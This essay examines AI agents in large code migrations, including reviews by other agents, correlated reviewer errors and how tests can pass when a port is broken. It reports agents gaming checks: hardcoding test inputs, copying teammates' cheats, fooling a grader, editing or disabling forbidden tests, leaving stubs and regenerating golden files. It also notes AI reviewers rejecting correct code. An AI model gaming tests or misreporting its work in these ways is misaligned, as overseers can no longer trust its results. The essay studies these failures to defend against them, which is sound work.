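In December 2025 Galen Hunt, an engineer at Microsoft, advertised a job on a team that wanted to eliminate all C and C++ code from the company by 2030. He gave its guiding goal as "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". After the advertisement attracted a lot of attention, Hunt added that the project was research and that Microsoft was not using AI to rewrite Windows in Rust.

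Arie van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernise a system of several million lines in months. Van Deursen admires the ambition and thinks Microsoft may even succeed, but worries that board members in government and finance, whose main problem is old software, might decide to wait for such engineers.

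Van Deursen wants them to start now on five preparatory tasks, which cost money but don't translate any code. They should untangle the old system so that its components can move one at a time. They should invest in people who understand what the system is supposed to do, because somebody will have to interpret every difference between the old and new versions. They should make the code more uniform, which makes any automatic translation easier. They should build up its tests, deriving many of them from what the old system does. They should make it possible to run the old and new versions of a component in parallel and compare the results.

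Five months after Hunt's advertisement, Bun's port went faster than the advertised goal. With one engineer in charge, it translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, a rate of almost 1.5 million lines a month, so the pace is possible. But Bun started with much of what van Deursen recommends, including a test suite with over a million checks and an engineer who had written the first version himself. It didn't meet the first condition, going component by component. Sumner moved everything together, which suggests that this condition isn't always necessary. If a tax system's authors have retired and its tests cover half of what it does, its owners would first have to build what Sumner already had, and faster translation would do little to shorten that work.

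### Leaving the mechanical part to a fixed program

Much of a migration consists of the same edit made thousands of times. An ordinary program can make these edits and, unlike a language model, does the same thing each time. The model then only has to handle the cases that vary. Google was early to combine the two at scale. A paper by Ziftci and colleagues at Google describes 39 migrations that produced 595 submitted changes and 93,574 edits, or about 157 edits per change.

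The fullest account of the method comes from Bloomberg, the financial data company. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two campaigns. One moved C++ projects from the company's own build system to the widely used CMake, with about 6,700 candidate repositories. The other, with about 1,900 candidate repositories, aimed to package each of the company's Python programs with the libraries it needs instead of having it draw on a shared set.

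Both campaigns followed the same steps for each repository. A fixed program classified the repository, gathered facts about it and filled in a prompt. The model then did the migration. Another fixed program checked the result and, if it found errors, sent them back to the model up to three times. Finally, the model wrote the pull request description. The central team looked through the pull requests in batches before sending them to the teams that owned the code.

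For C++, the model read the old build file and extracted the source files, libraries and settings into a structured list. A template, not the model, then generated the new file from this list. Any mistake was therefore either a wrong entry in the list or a bug in the template, and fixing a template bug once fixed it for every repository. About 1,900 of the C++ projects already had build files that followed a strict company standard, and for these Bloomberg had a converter that used no model.

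The Python repositories were too varied for templates, so the model edited them directly. The source code didn't contain all the information the model needed. For example, a program that imports `PIL` needs the `pillow` package, and a wrong guess about the package can pass the pipeline's checks and cause a failure only when the program runs. Bloomberg compared the imports in the code with records of what the programs had loaded in production. Corchero and colleagues consider these records essential but didn't compare the pipeline's results with and without them.

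The team let the model do more of the writing as models improved, but never let it do any of the checking. It had also tried having a model classify the repositories, but stopped because the model could put the same package in different categories on different runs. The tool for Python ended up with about 4,300 lines of ordinary code, 230 lines that call the model, and 3,600 lines of prompts and reference documents. All of this governs every migration the tool produces, and a person reading 400 lines an hour can get through it in about 20 hours. The agents worked in containers without network access and couldn't leave the repository's folder, so these limits didn't depend on the agents following instructions.

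The pipeline could also decline a job. It produced a pull request 80% of the time for the simplest kind of Python repository and about 55% of the time for two harder kinds. When it didn't, it had usually declined because the collected data showed something the tool couldn't migrate safely.

Bloomberg opened 2,333 pull requests by the end of April 2026 and counted the outcomes two months later. The last column excludes pull requests that were still undecided then.

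| Campaign | Pull requests | Merged | Rejected | No decision | Merged, as a share of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ build files | 2,039 | 698 (34.2%) | 165 (8.1%) | 1,176 (57.7%) | 81% |
| Python packaging | 294 | 31 (10.5%) | 64 (21.8%) | 199 (67.7%) | 33% |

Corchero and colleagues attribute much of the gap to how early the pipeline could detect an error. It built every C++ project and ran its tests before opening the pull request, so the owners received a change that already worked. Python owners had to deploy the program to find out whether the change worked, and they bore the risk if it failed. The C++ projects were also much more alike, which fits van Deursen's advice about uniform code. But the C++ campaign had also started earlier and had a part-time engineer to support reviews, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the early checks.

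Some of the rejected work was still useful. In 34 of the 51 Python repositories that rejected a pull request, the owners later did the migration themselves, and 14 of them reused most of the generated changes. Some owners had closed the request only because they couldn't add their own corrections to it.

### When small pull requests pile up

Most of Bloomberg's pull requests got no answer. The pipeline opened them in a few large batches, but the owners merged them at a steady pace, so a faster pipeline would mainly have lengthened the queue. Even a small pull request needs someone to understand, test and deploy it, and these had no deadline and brought the owners little immediate benefit.

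Other companies now work on the same scale. Spotify runs an agent across all its repositories, and *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) reports that teams had merged more than 1,500 of the agent's pull requests. That total leaves out the pull requests that weren't merged, and if Bloomberg had likewise reported only its 729 merged migrations and not the other 1,604 pull requests, readers would not have seen the bottleneck.

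GitHub avoided this problem because all 128 of its pull requests went to a team that wanted the port. Google avoids much of it by keeping its code in one shared repository, where a single change can update all the affected code at once, as Corchero and colleagues point out. A company whose code is spread over thousands of repositories has to persuade thousands of owners. It can make that easier by running each project's own tests first and letting owners edit the proposed change. Bloomberg plans to do both for Python. Otherwise, migrating in small steps, which is supposed to make oversight easier, can leave a company with half its programs on the old system for years.

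### What a person can inspect

Dividing the work also produces documents that a person can read. *CodeMeepo* (Habibi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a migration system built around this idea. Instead of conversing, its agents hand each other files, including an analysis of the old program, a list of milestones, a plan that matches each old name with a new one, and a report on each test run. A fixed program reads the reports and decides which agent runs next and when the migration ends, so an agent can't end the work by declaring it complete.

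CodeMeepo's ports of nine programs passed 1,334 of 1,348 tests, while those of an earlier system using the same model passed 1,129. The two systems differ in many ways, so this doesn't show how much the fixed controller helped. Habibi and colleagues also acknowledge the controller's weakness, writing that "deterministic processing of a mistaken report does not make it correct". If an agent wrongly reports that a milestone works, the controller moves on, and the plan looks just as orderly to a person who reads it afterwards.

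Logs show what the agents did and in what order. In Bun's history, the branch for removing code that bypasses Rust's safety checks merged back into the port 27 times, and the branch for fixing slowdowns did so 19 times. Someone deciding what to examine more closely could start with those two branches. The day before the merge, agents removed internal porting notes from the code, so later maintainers have to look for them in the history.

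Logs are easy to over-interpret, though. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* found that 88 of 6,755 commits carried the time zone of Sumner's computer, and it treats each of those as a human decision and the rest as the work of agents. But Sumner mostly steered the port by changing prompts, which leaves no commit under his name, and commits by an agent running on his computer would have carried the same time zone. The analysis also assumes that the typical nine-second gap between commits is the time a model needs to write one. With 64 agents at work, a commit every nine seconds would give each agent almost ten minutes per commit.

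Even with a careful guide and a complete log, reviewers can't tell whether an agent followed the guide in a particular file, or whether the guide was right about the old program. While translating the code that stores long file names, one agent put in a placeholder value, with a comment that a later phase, Phase B, would supply the real one. The history shows that Phase B and several further phases went by, but the placeholder was still there after the merge, when real projects grew large enough to hit the limit it set.

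## Using AI agents to review other agents' code

In the Bun port, other agents checked each file against the guide. Sumner calls this arrangement *adversarial review*, with one agent writing, two or more reviewing and another fixing. Every line of the port went through this review before an agent committed it, including the placeholder for long file names that stayed in the code until after the merge.

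The reviewers ran on the same model as the writer, but each started with a fresh *context*, the text a model can see while it works. The writer's context held the Zig original, the porting plan and its own reasoning. A reviewer got the diff and an instruction to assume that the code was wrong. To check a translation, it also needed the Zig file and the guides, but it never got the writer's reasoning. Sumner compares this to human review, where the author wants the code merged and so isn't the best judge of it. If the writer has justified a workaround to itself, that justification stays in its context, and a reviewer that read it might accept the workaround too.

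### A fault that the compiler accepted

Bun starts other programs and reads their output through pipes. When it has finished with a pipe, it asks libuv, a library written in C, to close it. An agent translated that step as the first line below, and a reviewer's objection led to the second:

```diff
-  pipe.close(Subprocess::on_pipe_close)
+  Box::leak(pipe).close(Subprocess::on_pipe_close)
```

Here `pipe` is a `Box`, a piece of memory with a single owner. Rust frees a `Box` automatically when its owner goes out of scope, which in this code happens right after the call to `close`. But libuv keeps the pipe's address, finishes closing the pipe a moment later and then calls `on_pipe_close`, which frees the memory. Without `Box::leak`, libuv would have used memory that Rust had already freed, and `on_pipe_close` would then have freed it again. Either mistake can crash a program or corrupt its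 data. `Box::leak` prevents the automatic free, so only `on_pipe_close` frees the memory.

The compiler accepted the first version because it tracks how long Rust code uses a piece of memory, and libuv isn't Rust code. libuv receives only an address, so the compiler can't detect that it will still use the memory after `close` returns. The same steps would have been correct in Zig, which doesn't free memory automatically, so translating them faithfully into Rust introduces the bug.

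The diff doesn't mention libuv's delay either. The reviewer had to know about it already, presumably because libuv is public and widely discussed. With a company's private library, a reviewer that saw only the diff would probably have missed the problem.

Sumner says this was one of many such catches but gives no total, so the share of faults the reviewers found is unknown. The reviewers missed the 19 known regressions. Most of those came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently, which two reviewers could easily both overlook.

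### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose each reviewer misses a fault with probability m. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability m², so two reviewers who each overlook 20 faults in 100 let only 4 through. If they always overlook the same faults, the second reviewer adds nothing and all 20 get through. In between, the result depends on the correlation ρ between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they always coincide:

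P(both miss) = m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

With m = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, this gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12. Twelve faults get through, three times as many as if the misses were independent. The last column of the table uses a higher miss rate, close to that of the best AI reviewers in a benchmark described below.

| Correlation ρ | Faults missed by both, if each misses 20 in 100 | Faults missed by both, if each misses 67 in 100 |
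|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 45 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 56 |
| 0.77 | 16 | 62 |
| 1 | 20 | 67 |

Two reviewers will tend to miss the same faults even if they never communicate, because some faults are harder to see than others.

Engineers ran into this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions at once and uses the majority output. This works best if the versions fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do by having 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students didn't communicate, and each program had to pass 200 tests. When Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs, the programs failed together far more often than expected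 by chance.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment using agents built on 23 models. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. On the million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Using another company's tool often made no difference. Among the 158 pairs of programs that came from different tools and both had failures, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

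Majority voting still helped, and Ron and colleagues consider it useful. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one bad program had caused more than half of all the failures, and two good programs can outvote it. Voting can't remove a mistake that two of the three programs share, and nearly a third of the groups still failed, on about 416 inputs each.

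An agent reviewing another agent's code will approve a mistake if it shares the misunderstanding that caused it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this, since two models that are both right would then count as sharing an error. Kim and colleagues also had some models mark the others' answers. The markers overrated models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too.

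The 0.77 in the table is the average correlation that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Between human forecasters, the correlation was 0.1 to 0.3. Misses in code review may correlate more or less than forecasting errors do.

### How many real defects AI reviewers find

The best recent figures come from *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI reviewers on 174 bugs that open-source Python projects had eventually fixed. The reviewers examined the pull requests that had introduced the bugs. The best reviewers found about a third of all the bugs and nearly half of the severe ones. Having a reviewer criticise and revise its own review raised every model's detection rate, by 3 to 13 percentage points.

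A detection rate of one third is probably too pessimistic for a port. All of these bugs had already slipped past whatever review the projects had, so the set leaves out the easy ones. The strongest model tested, GPT-5.2, dates from 2025. The reviewers also had no older version of the program to compare with, as reviewers of a port do. However, with a miss rate of 67% and a correlation of 0.77 between reviewers' misses, adding a second reviewer would raise detection only from 33% to 38%. A second reviewer whose misses were independent of the first's would raise it to 55%.

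Developers' opinions of a reviewer are a poor guide to its detection rate. In the same benchmark, 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, were useful, so developers might well like it, yet it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. Companies mostly publish figures on developers' opinions rather than detection rates. Uber reports that its AI reviewer covers over 90% of the roughly 65,000 changes its engineers make each week, and that engineers mark 75% of its comments as useful. Neither figure measures how many defects the reviewer misses. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested review over several rounds, as in a loop of writing and fixing code, and found that existing tools consistently missed many defects there too.

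AI reviewers also reject correct code. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found that language models reviewing chip designs rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models similarly tend to overcorrect when judging whether code meets its requirements. A reviewer that rejects nearly everything misses very few bugs, so the low miss rate for chips doesn't contradict Pereira and colleagues. In *RTLReviewBench*, asking models for their reasoning before their verdict helped more than any other change.

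False alarms matter more when faults are rare. Suppose 72 of Bun's 1,448 files contain a fault, and a reviewer catches a third of them but also objects to 10% of the good files. It then raises 24 justified objections and 138 unjustified ones. A human reader would waste time on the unjustified ones. In a loop like Sumner's, the fixing agent may act on them and damage correct code.

Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people and not decide what gets merged. Nobody can follow that advice literally for a million lines that no person will read. A realistic version is that code should never be merged on the AI reviewers' approval alone.

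### Ways to make reviewers more independent

Sumner's use of fresh contexts keeps the reviewer from seeing the writer's justifications, but both agents still have the same model's gaps in knowledge. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, estimated how much shared failures reduce the benefit of combining solutions. They had twelve models solve 224 programming problems, grouped the solutions and had each group vote. Groups of three and five achieved 43% and 44%, respectively, of the improvement that would have been possible if failures were independent, but groups from a single model achieved less than 30%.

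Datadog, which sells software for monitoring other software, is moving thousands of its web application's endpoints (the addresses where the application accepts requests) out of one large program into small services. In the workflow Lee (2026) describes, Anthropic's Claude Code changes the code and OpenAI's GPT-5 reviews it. A loop then runs the type checker and the tests, tries to start the server, and repairs any errors before a person sees the pull request.

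Using a second company's model as a reviewer helps, but results from Kim and colleagues suggest the benefit is small. After adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies on one leaderboard, and 7 points more often on another. The same-company pairs were different models, though, and two copies of one model would be more alike. The type checker and the server start may be more independent checks than GPT-5, because they don't depend on a language model's understanding of the code.

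Uber's AutoClean also combines agents with fixed programs. It removes *feature flags* (switches that turn a feature on or off) that are no longer needed. According to InfoQ's *Uber Autoclean Removes 1 Million Lines of Stale Code* (2026), agents work with PolyglotPiranha, a tool for structural edits, and the system fixes CI failures. A separate validation step called CodeCourt then checks each change before the team that owns the code reviews it. AutoClean has removed more than 16,000 flags and over a million lines. Bun's port added as many lines, but AutoClean's changes average only about 63 lines per flag, so people can still read every one. A port needs the separate validation step more because people don't read every change at the end.

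### When agents learn to cheat from each other

Agents that write and review code together can also learn bad habits from each other. Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code specifically to pass the tests, so an honest agent had to fail the faulty test or report it. An agent that cheated wrote code that checked for that test's input and returned the wrong answer.

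Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When the instructions stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy.

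Vaid also tried an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. It ran on the same model as the agents that cheated, which supports Sumner's decision to separate the roles. But rejecting a cheat didn't make it harmless, since 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it in the record cheated.

Warnings worked much better before the record showed the cheat as accepted. After an honest agent warned the team that the test was faulty, 20% of agents still cheated if the record carried no labels, compared with 82% if it showed the cheat as accepted. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Cheating also carried over to new problems in the same conversation, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

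Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But in another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Cheating has also spread without a planted example. When Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures, one found a way to fool the grader, and the trick spread within 27 minutes. Of the agents, 14% cheated and a quarter reported the cheating (Constantin, 2026, *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*).

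Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, looked for the same effect in an ordinary repository. Mawer planted a special case that made a test pass, with a comment saying that a colleague had approved it, and asked Claude Code to fix a different test that was failing. No agent wrote a special case of its own in 200 runs, but in the 80 of those runs where the code contained the planted one, no agent removed it. Agents porting a codebase are likely to copy such special cases, because they have instructions to reproduce what the old code does.

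For a migration, these results suggest using a new context for every task and keeping rejected code where other agents can't read it. In a shared folder like Bun's, an agent can find another agent's stub long before a reviewer objects to it. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, but letting warnings reach the team before then.

### What people should do with the reviews

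Reviewing each of Bun's 1,448 files twice produces 2,896 reviews in the translation stage alone, so a person can't read all of those either. The person can draw a random sample of files that both reviewers passed and compare them with the originals. If the sample is clean, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on the share of bad files among the rest. A sample of the reviewers' objections is also worth reading, to see how many were false alarms and what the fixing agent did about them.

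In *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, Osmani (2026) wants a person to work alongside the agent on every step for high-risk code, such as billing and permissions. Osmani also insists that a person, not an agent, should decide which code is high-risk.

Planting known faults is the most direct way to measure what share of faults the reviewers find. Suppose a person hides 40 faults in a copy of the port, and the reviewers find 30 of them along with 90 real ones. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, they have found about 75% of the real faults, so there were about 120 real faults and about 30 remain. With only 40 planted faults, this estimate is rough, and anywhere from 15 to 60 real faults could plausibly remain. *RTLReviewBench* reports that real bugs exposed weaknesses in reviewers that artificial bugs hid, so a team should plant bugs from its own history where it can. For a port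 from Zig to Rust, Bun's 19 regressions would be a good start.

Comparing two reviewers' lists gives an estimate of the total number of faults without planting any, but it assumes that the reviewers find faults independently. If one finds 50 faults, the other finds 40, and 30 are on both lists, the estimate is 50 × 40 / 30, or about 67. The reviewers have found 60 between them, so about 7 would be left. If they share blind spots, the true number is higher, and we can't tell from the lists how much higher.

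Voting is a poor way to settle disagreements between reviewers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so a lone objection is worth checking even if every other reviewer approves.

Unanimous reviewers can be wrong too. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, including some told to refute the finding, all agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a security flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist. In a migration, the person settling a dispute can often ask for an input that is expected to make the old and new programs behave differently, then run both programs on it.

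## Checking that the old code was replaced and the tests were kept

Running the old and new programs on the same input can reveal differences in behavior, but an untouched copy of the old program would also pass this comparison. An overseer therefore has to check separately that the old code was replaced. The overseer also has to check the tests, because agents that can edit them can make a failing suite pass without fixing the new code.

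### Why the old program passes every test

When a developer fixes a bug, at least one test usually fails before the fix and passes after it, which is evidence that the developer changed the code. A migration starts with every test passing and, at best, ends the same way. If the owner of the online shop asks an agent to move the shop from TypeScript to Rust, and the agent hands back the TypeScript unchanged, every test still passes. Adding tests wouldn't catch this, because their expected answers come from the old program.

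An agent can also write a thin layer of Rust that forwards every request to the old TypeScript, which passes the tests just as easily. Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Refactor Bench*, call a test suite's inability to detect such cases *blindness*. They require a migration to meet two conditions:

1. The new stack (language, framework, platform or build system) builds the product, and the old stack is gone from both the source and the build.
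2. The product's observable behaviour is the same as before. This covers anything that people or programs outside it may depend on, such as its output, its replies to web requests and the files it installs.

### What happened in 520 attempts

The benchmark has 20 real open-source projects totaling about 867,000 lines, including the database SQLite and the compression library zlib. An agent gets a project, the tools for both stacks and 6 to 30 hours, but no internet access. Its port then goes through three stages.

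The check starts with an audit, in which a language model reads the old and new source and answers questions specific to the project, such as whether the build still compiles any C. The model answers each question three times, and the majority answer counts. A port that fails any question scores zero.

Hong and colleagues ran the original programs and recorded the results as 130,118 checks, which the agents doing the migration never see. A port must then pass every check for its project.

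Finally, six other agents get an hour each with both versions to look for remaining differences. They can reject a port only by supplying a test that consistently passes on the original and fails on the port.

Of 520 runs, 28 passed all three stages. Another 30 passed every recorded check but failed the audit, because they had kept the behaviour by not doing the migration as specified. In 252 runs the agent migrated the program but broke some of its behaviour, and in 150 it neither migrated the program as specified nor kept all of its behaviour. The remaining 60 passed the audit and all the checks, but one of the six agents then found a difference, typically within 17 minutes. If the recorded checks had been the only test, 118 runs would have passed, and 90 of those would have been false successes.

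Of the 340 ports that passed the audit, 58% passed at least 99% of the checks, but only 26% passed them all. The remaining failures can matter to users. Four models moved a web application from the framework Vue to React and passed all but one of 21,769 checks. The original application sends visitors to an address ending in `/#/`, but the ports left them at `/`, which breaks bookmarks and shared links. The differences that the six agents found were more obscure. For example, one library that reads settings files originally accepted a comma as the decimal separator in a time, but a port treated such a time as ordinary text.

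| Kind of migration | Runs | Passed the audit | Also passed all checks | Passed everything | Mean score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build system | 78 | 63 | 34 | 6 | 31.4 |
| Platform | 78 | 45 | 17 | 4 | 17.2 |
| Framework | 182 | 132 | 25 | 14 | 12.0 |
| Language | 182 | 100 | 12 | 4 | 5.6 |
| All | 520 | 340 | 88 | 28 | 13.4 |

Ports of build systems scored much higher than ports of frameworks, but the same share of runs, 7.7%, passed everything in both groups. A port gets 40 points for passing the first two stages and 10 more for each of the six agents that finds nothing, so a port that nearly succeeds still scores well. The successes came from very few projects. All six for build systems were ports of the same project, and nine of the 14 for frameworks were ports of a web server with only 803 lines. None of the 52 attempts to port a program to Rust passed everything.

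Hong and colleagues tested eight models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.2. The total of 28 includes runs with little or no reasoning. The best configuration of Opus 5 passed everything on 5 of 20 projects and scored 47. The benchmark came out in August 2026, and its published scores don't include the stronger models released since, so success rates are probably higher now. But stronger models also find more faults. Two of the six searching agents ran on Opus 5, and each found a difference in more than half of the ports, while the other four each found one in about a quarter. Without the two Opus 5 agents, 46 ports would have passed instead of 28.

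### How far to trust the audit

GPT-5.6 Sol conducted the audit. To check its verdicts, two software researchers judged 156 of the runs and agreed with it on 140 (90%). Corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.795, where 1 is perfect. In 14 of the 16 disagreements, the model had rejected a port that the person accepted, so it erred mostly by being too strict. However, only one person judged each run, using the same questions as the model, so the comparison can't show whether the questions were right.

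At least one of the audit's questions is debatable. In five of the 30 runs that passed the checks but failed the audit, the agent had rewritten a text-formatting library from C to Rust. All 4,184 checks passed and no C remained in the build. The ports failed the audit because the Rust copied the C statement by statement, including its manual memory management, and so lacked the safety that people usually choose Rust for. That objection is reasonable, but the agents did rewrite the library. Bun's port is also a close transcription, but its agents worked out memory ownership first, and only about 4% of the resulting code is in blocks that can bypass Rust's safety checks, so it might have passed this question. A team should decide before the port starts whether a transcription is good enough.

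It should also decide when the old source must be removed. A line count from May 2026, quoted in the FreeBSD forum thread *AI and Rust triggers*, lists 1,298 Zig files with 711,112 lines alongside Bun's 1,443 new Rust files. That migration was unfinished by the benchmark's first condition. But unused old files are mostly clutter, and it matters more whether the build still depends on the old code. One way to check is to build the port on a machine that has no compiler for the old language. If the build succeeds, it compiled none of the old source, but somebody should still check that it doesn't include a library compiled from that source earlier.

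### How tests can pass when the port is broken

Stubs, which Bun's agents wrote to get the code to compile, are the simplest case. In the shop, where orders of 50 euros or more ship free, a stub for the delivery charge could look like this:

```rust
fn delivery_charge(order_total: u32) -> u32 {
    0
}
```

The function compiles, and a test with a 50-euro order passes because the correct charge for that order is zero. Only a test with a smaller order exposes the stub. Rust has a standard marker for unfinished functions, `todo!()`, which compiles but crashes the program when the function runs. A text search finds every `todo!()` in seconds, but finding a stub that returns a plausible value requires a good test or an attentive reader.

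An agent can also write code that works only for the tests it has seen. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents built 30 programs from a description and visible tests that each covered one feature. Hidden tests then combined those features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones, with gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points for Claude Code. One agent, asked to write a compiler, wrote 2,900 lines of code that looked up the test inputs in a table.

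The gap was usually larger for larger programs. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. This trend probably doesn't extend to Bun, because the tasks averaged one visible test per 330 lines of code, while Bun has about one per nine lines of the original Zig.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended task. *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't by itself evidence of reward hacking, since the agent may have made a mistake. In either case, the visible tests make the program look better than it is.

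Agents that can edit the tests can make them pass without fixing the code. In *RepoRescue*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked agents to repair 193 Python projects that no longer worked with current versions of Python and its libraries. The instructions forbade editing tests. Four systems built on Claude Code appeared to repair 37% to 51% of the projects. When the researchers removed all edits to test files and ran the tests again, only 20% to 24% still passed. GPT-5.2, running in OpenAI's Codex, lost only 4% of its successes this way. About nine in ten of the forbidden edits were plausible updates, such as moving tests to a newer testing library, and the rest disabled tests or loosened their requirements.

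In everyday work, agents seem to leave existing tests alone more than people do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests in Java projects and found that those with agent involvement were less likely to change or delete tests. Of the 472 performance fixes in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) in which agents touched tests, only three removed any.

But a test can lose its value without being deleted. Many of the test files that Codex changed in those fixes, mostly in one project, were regenerated *golden files*, which store a program's expected output. In a migration, golden files recorded from the old program define the correct output for the port. If an agent regenerates them by running the port, the tests compare the port with itself and pass even if its output differs from the old program's.

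*Mocks*, which replace real components during a test, cause a related problem. If a test of the shop's checkout uses a mock for the delivery charge, it passes even when the real function is a stub. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' commits to tests added mocks, compared with 26% of other commits.

When the tests are in the same language as the program, somebody has to translate them too, and some may get lost. In *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust*, Le-Anh, Le and colleagues (2026) ported eight C libraries with their own system, RustPrint, and with Claude Code. The agent that translated the tests for each port tended to leave out tests for features the port had lost, so each port looked better on its own tests than it should have.

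To correct for this, Le-Anh and colleagues had another agent adapt each port's tests to the other port. Claude Code's ports passed an average of 94% of their own tests but only 66% of RustPrint's. The difference was largest for a fixed-point arithmetic library, where Claude Code's port passed all of its own tests but only 45% of RustPrint's. RustPrint's ports did well on both sets. Some of Claude Code's failures may come from the adaptation, since a test written for one port's functions may not fit the other's. RustPrint's makers also ran the comparison themselves. Still, a port that passes all its own tests but fails more than half of another set needs investigating.

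### Protecting the tests

The most effective protection is to make the test files read-only for the agents, or to restore them from the old version before every run that counts. Lin and colleagues blocked test edits for two of their systems. One of them, Kimi K2.5, then repaired 41.5% of the projects. When it could edit the tests, only 22.8% still counted as repaired after the researchers undid those edits. Blocking the edits led it to make real repairs that it had skipped before.

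Some tests have to change in a port, and a person can read those changes even when the port itself is far too long to read. The Hacker News commenter xiphias2 objected that Bun's port dealt with failing tests by changing them. Sumner replied that the merge had not deleted any test files, skipped any existing tests or removed any of their assertions (the individual checks inside a test). It had changed 28 test files, adding 1,312 lines and removing 141. At 400 lines an hour, anyone could check this claim in under four hours. The changes include five new tests that record known bugs in the port and were disabled from the start. The tests for nested settings files also now use 200,000 levels of nesting instead of 25,000, which no longer causes an error.

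If the tests need translating, a fixed program can list every old test and require either a matching new one or a written reason for its absence. An agent that didn't write the port should translate the tests, preferably without seeing the port's code.

Counting assertions before and after the port reveals tests that have lost part of their content. The count has to come from an actual run. kant2002, in *Analysis of changes in the Bun codebase after the rewrite*, searched Bun's source text and found 18,610 tests in 1,546 files, while warning that the real number was higher. Sumner reports far more from the test runs:

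| Platform | Assertions | Tests | Test files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 1,386,826 | 60,624 | 4,174 |
| macOS | 1,259,953 | 58,850 | 4,175 |
| Windows | 1,007,544 | 57,337 | 4,173 |

The Windows run had 5% fewer tests than the Linux run but 27% fewer assertions. Differences in platform features may explain this, but a count of tests or files would hardly have shown the gap in assertions. Each platform therefore needs comparing with its own earlier count. Sumner gives no such figures for the last Zig version, so the table alone can't show that no tests or assertions were lost. Any tolerance for lost tests also has to suit the size of the suite. Lin and colleagues accepted a repair if the number of passing tests stayed within 5% of the original, which is sensible for a project with 165 tests, their median, but would let about 3,000 tests disappear in Bun.

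Somebody should also confirm that the tests ran, as Sumner did by hand before merging. A quick check is to break one function on purpose and see whether CI reports a failure on every platform.

Finally, a team can hide some tests from the agents until the end, while leaving them enough visible tests to work from. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) mostly gives agents visible tests to use while they work and keeps stricter ones for the final score. Its 20 long tasks include porting Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, from Go to Rust. In 13.8% of 1,300 runs, agents tried to exploit the test setup or the environment. Before using a task, Desai and colleagues have an agent look for ways to pass without doing the work, and they close any loopholes it finds. A team could do the same before a migration.

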